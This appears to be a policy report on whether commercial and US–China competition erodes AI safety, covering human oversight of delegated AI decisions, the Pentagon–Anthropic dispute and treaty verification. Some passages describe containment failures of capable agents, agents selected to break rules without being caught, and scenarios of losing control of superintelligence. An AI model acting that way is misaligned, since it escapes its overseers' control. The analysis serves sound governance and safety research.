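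"Competitive dynamics" had an average score of 3.49, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would lead to catastrophe if companies and governments took no new precautions, and about a 7 per cent chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

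Competition looked less important when every expert chose three main concerns from the whole list. Twenty-seven per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and competitive dynamics were not in the top five. The experts had rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, which may explain part of the gap. Specialists in racing may understand its dangers better than others, or they may have taken up the subject because it already worried them.

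The survey cannot settle whether competition lowers safety. The experts rated a description that already included the claim that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so they were judging how much harm this would do. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the figure for competition is less unusual than it might seem. Han was one of the experts and is a co-author, so the survey and the experiment are not wholly independent.

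### Other explanations

Developers might neglect safety even if they had no rivals, for example because they were overconfident. When tests are as ambiguous as Anthropic found them, an optimist can see no reason to wait, even if a pessimist would see one in the same results.

The risk that someone releases a dangerous model rises with the number of developers, even if none of them is in a hurry. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Reassuring developers about their rivals' intentions would not reduce this risk, but requiring an outside judgement before release might.

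Containment may have failed because nobody yet knows how to control highly capable agents reliably, but that does not explain why a developer keeps training such agents before it has solved the problem. The developer might be responding to competition, expect large benefits, or think the danger is small.

Some of the failures may come from weak management. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company cut frontier training off from the live internet after its September pause and set up a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If a company can introduce such precautions within two months, adopting them earlier would probably not have set it back much in the race. That suggests an oversight more than a deliberate sacrifice of safety for speed, although hurrying makes oversights more likely.

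The explanations call for different remedies. Inspections would help if managers are careless, even in an industry with one company. If developers are careful but fear losing their place to rivals, they need a common rule or a credible promise from those rivals. Fear of rivals best explains Anthropic's withdrawn promise, because the company gave that reason itself. Poor management and technical difficulty explain the containment failures at least as well as fear of rivals does.

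### How to isolate the effect of competition

Researchers could improve the experiment by having some people play alone, with the same risks and the same rewards for speed but no rival. If these solo players acted unsafely as often as the paired players, competition would not be the cause. In another version, one player's setback could wipe out both players' earnings, as a catastrophe would.

For real companies, the most useful evidence would come from a rival's unexpected release. Suppose a competitor launches an excellent coding model. One developer, which depends on customers who write software, cuts testing of its next model from 60 days to 35. Another, which sells mainly to different customers, cuts its testing from 60 days to 50. Better automation might explain the 10 days that both cut. The first developer's further cut of 15 days would be an estimate of the effect of competition.

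The estimate would be sound only if the two developers' testing would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to establish with so few companies. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison over many releases and choose their measures in advance. They would also need to count the serious faults found after each release, because shorter testing does not lower safety if it misses nothing.

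Companies hold most of the information about whether competition has lowered safety. Evaluators embedded in these companies could record when testing began and ended, which tests managers waived, and whether managers discussed a rival's plans when deciding to release a model.

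## Whether competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI

Most organisations that use AI have never trained a frontier model, and no evaluator works inside them. Competition may still affect how much they let AI decide. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI would have no reason to scheme for power if people freely gave it that power.

### How human checking disappears

Companies start handing work to AI when it can do a job faster or more cheaply than staff. At first people check its work. But a company can double an AI system's output by renting more computers, while it has to recruit and train every extra reviewer. Checking soon becomes the slowest and most expensive step. One company drops it, then charges less or answers sooner, and its rivals lose customers until they do the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep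 strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they cannot compete. Employers also pay taxes and follow workplace rules for people, while few equivalent taxes or rules apply to AI.

People also hand more decisions to AI as they become familiar with it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates this with a story it calls speculative. Overseers check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company removes them to save money. Instructions also become vaguer, so a company that once described each advert in detail now asks for a whole campaign and gives the AI access to a bank account to carry it out.

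An AI system's work is harder to check when its instructions are vague. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that make a system more of an agent: it works out how to reach a goal, acts without a person in between, pursues a measurable objective, and plans over a long period. The paper compares a search engine with a system that writes a literature review on request. People using the search engine decide which papers matter, but those who receive the finished review may never see the papers the system left out, and could check its choice only by repeating much of the search.

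Once AI has taken over a role, people may find it hard to take back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to replace it, so few trained people may be left to return to the job. Hendrycks adds that a system tightly built into daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

Kulveit and colleagues think handing decisions to AI could permanently disempower humanity even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

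### An insurer with too few reviewers

Suppose an insurer's AI agents settle 10,000 claims a day. A reviewer costs $400 a day and can check 200 claims, so each check costs $2. The insurer has ten reviewers, who can check 2,000 claims a day. Checking all 10,000 would take 50 reviewers and cost $20,000 a day, while the AI might cost $1,000.

The agents get 1 per cent of claims wrong, and reviewers notice 60 per cent of those mistakes. An average check therefore prevents 0.006 mistakes, and reviewing every claim pays if

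0.006 × cost of a mistake to the insurer > $2

Checking an AI's decisions on claims saves an insurer money when a mistake costs it more than $333. Suppose a rival stops checking and settles claims in minutes. Some of the insurer's customers then leave to avoid waiting, which costs it another 50 cents for every claim it checks. Checking now saves money only if a mistake costs more than $417.

| Cost of a mistake to the insurer | Value of a check | No rival has dropped review ($2.00 a check) | A rival has dropped review ($2.50 a check) |
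|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.60 | Drop review | Drop review |
| $400 | $2.40 | Keep review | Drop review |
| $500 | $3.00 | Keep review | Keep review |

Competition changes the decision only in the middle row. An insurer that loses $100 per mistake would drop review even if it had no rivals, because its customers bear the rest of the harm.

If each mistake did $500 of harm and the insurer were liable for all of it, the insurer would keep reviewing claims whatever its rivals did. But if only one victim in five won compensation, it would expect to pay $100 per mistake and would drop review. A rule requiring every insurer to review its claims would remove the extra 50 cents, because nobody could gain customers by skipping review. The insurer in the middle row would then comply willingly, while the one in the top row would need inspectors and penalties.

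The insurer could also check only the doubtful claims. Suppose the agents can flag 2,000 claims that contain 80 of the day's 100 mistakes. Ten reviewers checking those claims would catch 48 mistakes, compared with 60 if 50 reviewers checked everything. Each check costs $2. Checking a flagged claim saves an average of $2.40 even for an insurer that loses only $100 per mistake, so the insurer would keep its ten reviewers unless a rival had dropped review. Checking one of the other 8,000 claims would prevent an average of only 75 cents of harm to everyone. Much delegation is therefore sensible, and a rule that required a person to check every decision would waste money.

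The calculation is different when a rare mistake would be disastrous. Suppose the agents run part of a power grid, and one decision in a billion causes a $10 billion blackout. A check that caught 60 per cent of such decisions would be worth $6 per decision checked. But at 10,000 decisions a day, the operator would wait about 270 years on average for one such mistake. Its reviewers would seem to be achieving nothing, and Hendrycks expects companies to remove reviewers when that happens. A second AI model could check each decision for a few cents, though two models with similar training may miss the same mistakes.

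### Reasons to doubt the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect businesses to keep control of their AI because poorly controlled systems make too many costly errors. They describe many options between approving every decision and trusting the AI completely, such as audits, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Their argument about errors is persuasive for mistakes that cost the company money, like those in the bottom row of the table, but much less so for mistakes that mainly hurt other people.

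*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt it by causing political upheaval or by leaving companies with too few customers to pay for new data centres. Such an interruption might give people time to take back some roles, but it would be painful.

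Hendrycks also claims that competition will select for selfish AI agents. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so he expects it to do better and its users to copy it. But customers and regulators influence which agents survive, much as breeders choose dogs, and they can choose obedient agents. Their choices protect people only from faults that people notice and care about, however. Breeders have also produced dogs that struggle to breathe because buyers liked flat faces.

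His historical evidence may also have another explanation. He argues that competition led developers to abandon transparent programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, for deep learning systems that nobody fully understands. Researchers with no competitors would probably have made the same choice, because deep learning worked better.

### Delegation inside AI companies

If competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI, this should appear early at AI companies, which compete hard and have the best agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of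 tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents still failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

These success rates measure what agents can do alone, and a person may still have checked the results. The volume of work better indicates how closely anyone could have checked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday.

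At Anthropic, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind this figure came from Claude itself.

Google has kept people involved in most of its work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI writes three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that developers review it afterwards. In October 2026, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that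 AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's rapid releases, and that people would continue to oversee the process (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

The companies measure different things, so we can't tell from their figures which has delegated most. AI's usefulness seems to explain much of the change. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months with frontier agents. People might want that trade even in a company with no rivals. But competition makes each saved hour more valuable, which makes it harder to justify spending time on careful review. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called in September for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown, so he evidently felt this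 pressure at OpenAI.

Some checking may move to a later stage. OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A manuscript is easy to correct after publication, but a model may be harder to correct once customers are using it or it has helped train its successor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

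Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, but said frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to control them.

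Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

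The dispute is about who may forbid a use of AI, and does not show that the Pentagon has let Claude decide whom to kill. Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

Military competition is a strong reason to let drones fire without a person's approval. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that has to wait for approval may then be unable to fire. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. By contrast, AI's low cost would make mass surveillance attractive even to a government with no enemies, since no agency could employ enough people to read everything that AI can read.

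Competition between suppliers also weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic in February. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard if those terms are as strict as the ones it wanted. If they are looser, the Pentagon found a more accommodating supplier, as the racing argument would lead one to expect. Anthropic's refusal led to a loss, but the company still went public in November.

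### A government office with no rivals

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can hand decisions to a computer program without competition pushing it to. From 2015, the government used a program much simpler than modern AI to look for welfare recipients who might have been overpaid. The program divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had declared. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits while unemployed, appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the program could calculate a debt that did not exist.

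Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, for example by asking employers for pay records. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

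The government wanted to save money and had no competitor to beat. As with the insurer in the top row of the table, most of the harm fell on others, in this case the people who received false debts. A rule against racing would have made no difference. The scheme was already unlawful, but the law did little to restrain it until victims took the government to court.

Robodebt also shows that people can take back a role they have given to an automated system. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in late 2019, then agreed to refund the money. It could take the role back fairly easily because the program did one narrow task and the department still had staff who knew how to do it properly. A company that had replaced a whole profession with AI would find it much harder to go back.

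### What a human-oversight rule can achieve

The EU's AI Act sets a common rule for human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, including many in hiring, credit, education, welfare and policing. It exempts systems used only for military purposes. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their decisions and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

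The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank might therefore assign one trained overseer to thousands of credit decisions a day and argue that this is effective oversight. The rule removes the advantage of having no oversight, but a company could still gain by having less oversight than its rivals.

It also applies later than legislators first planned. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards were late, and as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive. Until the duties apply, EU data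 protection law gives people some protection against important decisions that a computer makes alone.

A human reviewer may not notice that a decision is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. If the insurer's reviewers noticed only 20 per cent of mistakes, a $2 check would prevent just $1 of harm. Even an insurer liable for all the harm would then be right to drop review.

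Better AI does not necessarily make human review more useful. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. However, most of these experiments measured ordinary accuracy, and human review may still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters.

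Reviewers also need time to consider each decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a computer system to help reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months. According to the report, the doctors formally made each decision but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on it. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

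In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. He warned that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look legitimate and take the blame when it fails. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

Airports already test their baggage screeners in a way that regulators could copy. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. A regulator could have companies mix known mistakes into the cases their reviewers check and set a minimum share that the reviewers must catch. Every competitor would then have to give its reviewers enough time to reach that minimum, and 1.2 seconds a case would probably not be enough.

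## Whether rules can hold between rival countries

A regulator can require every company in its own country to test its reviewers or wait before using a new model, but it has no power over companies abroad. Sacks therefore fears that American rules would make the country lose its lead over China, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for the same reason. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, he told reporters that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

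People who fear advanced AI have as much reason to raise this objection as people who want to profit from it. If Chinese developers took fewer precautions than American ones, the world would still get the same AI under an American rule, only a few months later and from a less careful builder. An authoritarian government might then use it to make its power permanent, and American officials would have lost much of their influence over how anyone built it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers for customers, makes part of this argument in an essay about 2028, writing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

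The objection assumes that China is close enough to overtake America, that it would keep going if America slowed down, and that developing advanced AI first would bring a decisive advantage.

### How far behind China is

Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues similarly estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race, so people on opposite sides of the debate agree that China is close. Both figures are rough, and comparisons of public models can understate the American lead because American companies keep some of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

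The gap in computing power is much wider. A United Nations scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

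An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes that harder by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China can still buy some chips under licence, the best of which is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of these because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind.

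The rule is too new to have shown its effect. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access.

Whether America could slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast it develops AI compared with China. If America were seven months ahead and each country produced a new generation of models every six months, a rule that added two and a half months to each American generation would erase the lead within three generations. But if chip controls stretched each Chinese generation to 12 months, American developers would need only eight and a half months under the rule and would still pull further ahead. This is why Amodei wants tighter export controls, but the controls would fail if Chinese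 companies could smuggle chips, steal models or make good chips themselves.

Chinese developers may also slow down somewhat when American ones do. Some of them use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The more they depend on this, the less they can gain while the better models aren't improving.

A lead also helps with safety only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety work, and a government worried about its rival can always find a reason to put that off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race to stay ahead partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead and do extra safety work. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the American government would use the time this way, since the Trump administration has shown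 little concern about alignment.

### Whether China would keep going

Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China's leaders know where they are behind and are "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up with and surpass America. He cited remarks on AI that Xi Jinping made to senior party leaders that April (Chhabra, 2025). But a government can want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that America has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, because it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

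Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that favour competition with China.

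Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages haste, makes it harder to cooperate with rivals, and can persuade the other side to start racing. The Cold War offers a precedent. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the end of 1961, American intelligence had established that the United States was ahead, but the country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces.

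Changing how politicians talk would not end the competition, though. Chinese companies would still want OpenAI's customers, and a government that isn't racing today could still take advantage of an American slowdown. Since China's aims are in doubt, it makes more sense to find out what its leaders would agree to than to assume they would slow down without being asked.

Amodei's September essay called for pacing and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would serve nobody's interests, TechRadar reports. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a slowdown whose stated purpose includes keeping America ahead.

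### What arriving first would gain

If AI could rapidly improve itself, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming. Some analysts fear that the leading country could then locate its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal the technology before the lead becomes decisive. Governments may act on the fear even though nobody can yet settle the question.

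Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that racing to superintelligence is risky for a country. America might lose the race it had encouraged China to join, or the race might lead to war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch its missiles. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals, so two governments could each believe that they would win. If one seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack first. They consider such an attack on a nuclear-armed rival hard to imagine now, but more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

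The third risk is that the winner loses control of its AI. Racing leaves less time for safety research and makes governments more secretive and less willing to share safety methods. If the winner lost control, the loser would suffer too, so it would hardly matter which country had been first.

The table uses invented figures to show how this risk affects the choice. A superintelligence that America builds and controls scores 100, and one that nobody controls scores 0. A developer in a hurry has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, compared with 10 per cent for a careful one. America has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence first if both countries race or both slow down, but only 60 per cent if it slows down alone.

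| | Average score if America values a superintelligence under Chinese control at 20 | Average score if it values one at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 74 | 78 |
| America slows down alone | 60 | 80 |
| Both slow down | 83 | 88 |

Slowing down alone is much worse than racing for an American government that dreads a Chinese victory, and slightly better than racing for one that minds it less. Both governments do best if the two countries slow down together. The objection is therefore a serious argument against a long slowdown by one country, but a weak one against an agreement in which each side can check that the other is complying.

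### What an agreement would have to verify

Amodei's September plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and Amodei says a central problem is that compliance is hard to verify.

| What they check | How the check could work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Register new chips at the factory, and trace older ones through sales records and intelligence | Smuggled chips, and chips from undeclared factories |
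| Data centres | Look for heavy power use, follow up tips from whistleblowers, and inspect suspicious sites | Small sites, and AI chips inside ordinary data centres |
| Training runs | Have inspectors or tamper-resistant devices on the chips tell training from ordinary use, and count the operations | Runs split between sites, and new methods that need fewer operations |
| The pace of automated research | Record how much computing power AI agents spend on research, and place evaluators inside companies | Research that looks like ordinary use of a finished model |

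Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track because so few factories make the best ones. Export controls that preserve America's lead now could make a later agreement harder to verify. If they push China into building a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, in a country with a new reason to hide it.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors were stationed for 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. A trained model is harder to track than something as large as a missile because it can be sent out of a data centre over a network, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips are doing. That could expose trade secrets and military work.

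Rules on automated research would be the hardest to verify. An AI agent that invents a better training method is a finished model in use, like one that answers customers' questions, so a device that detects only training would miss it. The agent may also need only small experiments. Evaluators with access to a company's records could tell the difference, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators see the records of its best developers. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to begin preparing verification measures and to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

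### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

Scher and colleagues outline a possible international agreement led by the United States and China through an executive council. The two countries would persuade others to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by threatening sanctions. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to take part because they expect that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years.

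The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit. People could keep using existing models, including those that exceeded the limit.

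Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a prohibited run would take them about two years:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

A secret cluster 100 times as large would cost about $50 million and could finish the same run in a week. It would use perhaps two or three megawatts, about as much as a large hospital, so power records alone might not reveal it. Inspectors would therefore have to find medium-sized clusters as well as the enormous ones that companies use today.

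Better algorithms would gradually make this limit ineffective, as they would the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Bengio and colleagues estimated that algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10²⁴ operations in five years what now takes 10²⁶. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it would take about two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms, as governments already restrict some work on nuclear and chemical weapons. This ban is the treaty's weakest point, because a few people developing a better algorithm are much harder to find than a warehouse of chips.

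Scher and colleagues believe their design would work technically if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist. They also acknowledge that it would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the design is worth these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic. Someone who considers that unlikely would reject the ban, but might still want the chip registry and inspections for a milder agreement, such as one that limited how quickly each country scaled up its training runs.

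Rendall and colleagues place more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if governments never agreed on limits. It would make whoever built advanced AI first more likely to know how to control it. It also needs much less verification, because a country that receives a good safety method has its own reasons to use it.

### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration's trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve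 America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

If an American AI agent broke into Chinese systems by accident, a prompt warning through the channel might keep Chinese officials from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the channel nor the exchange limits how fast anyone develops AI.

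Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the understanding that Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vague. An officer who approved a long list of AI-selected targets in a few seconds would arguably satisfy it, and Bessent described no way to check compliance. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account from the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention the agreement, but it reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

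On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chinese officials say they want global rules centred on the United Nations. Guo repeated this on 28 September and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to help countries cooperate on innovation, and China has not offered to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

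Both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, along with more than 80 others. The United States had refused to sign the previous year's declaration. The New Delhi text is not binding, and MeriTalk reports that it emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures" and innovation, whereas the first summit's declaration, in 2023, focused heavily on safety. More countries signed this weaker text than signed the 2023 declaration.

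All 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations beforehand, governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, presented evidence but deliberately made no policy recommendations. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a separate UN process on verifying frontier AI and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would need the consent of the two countries with most of the computing power.

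Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The new American chip controls took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts expect them to test the improvement in relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).
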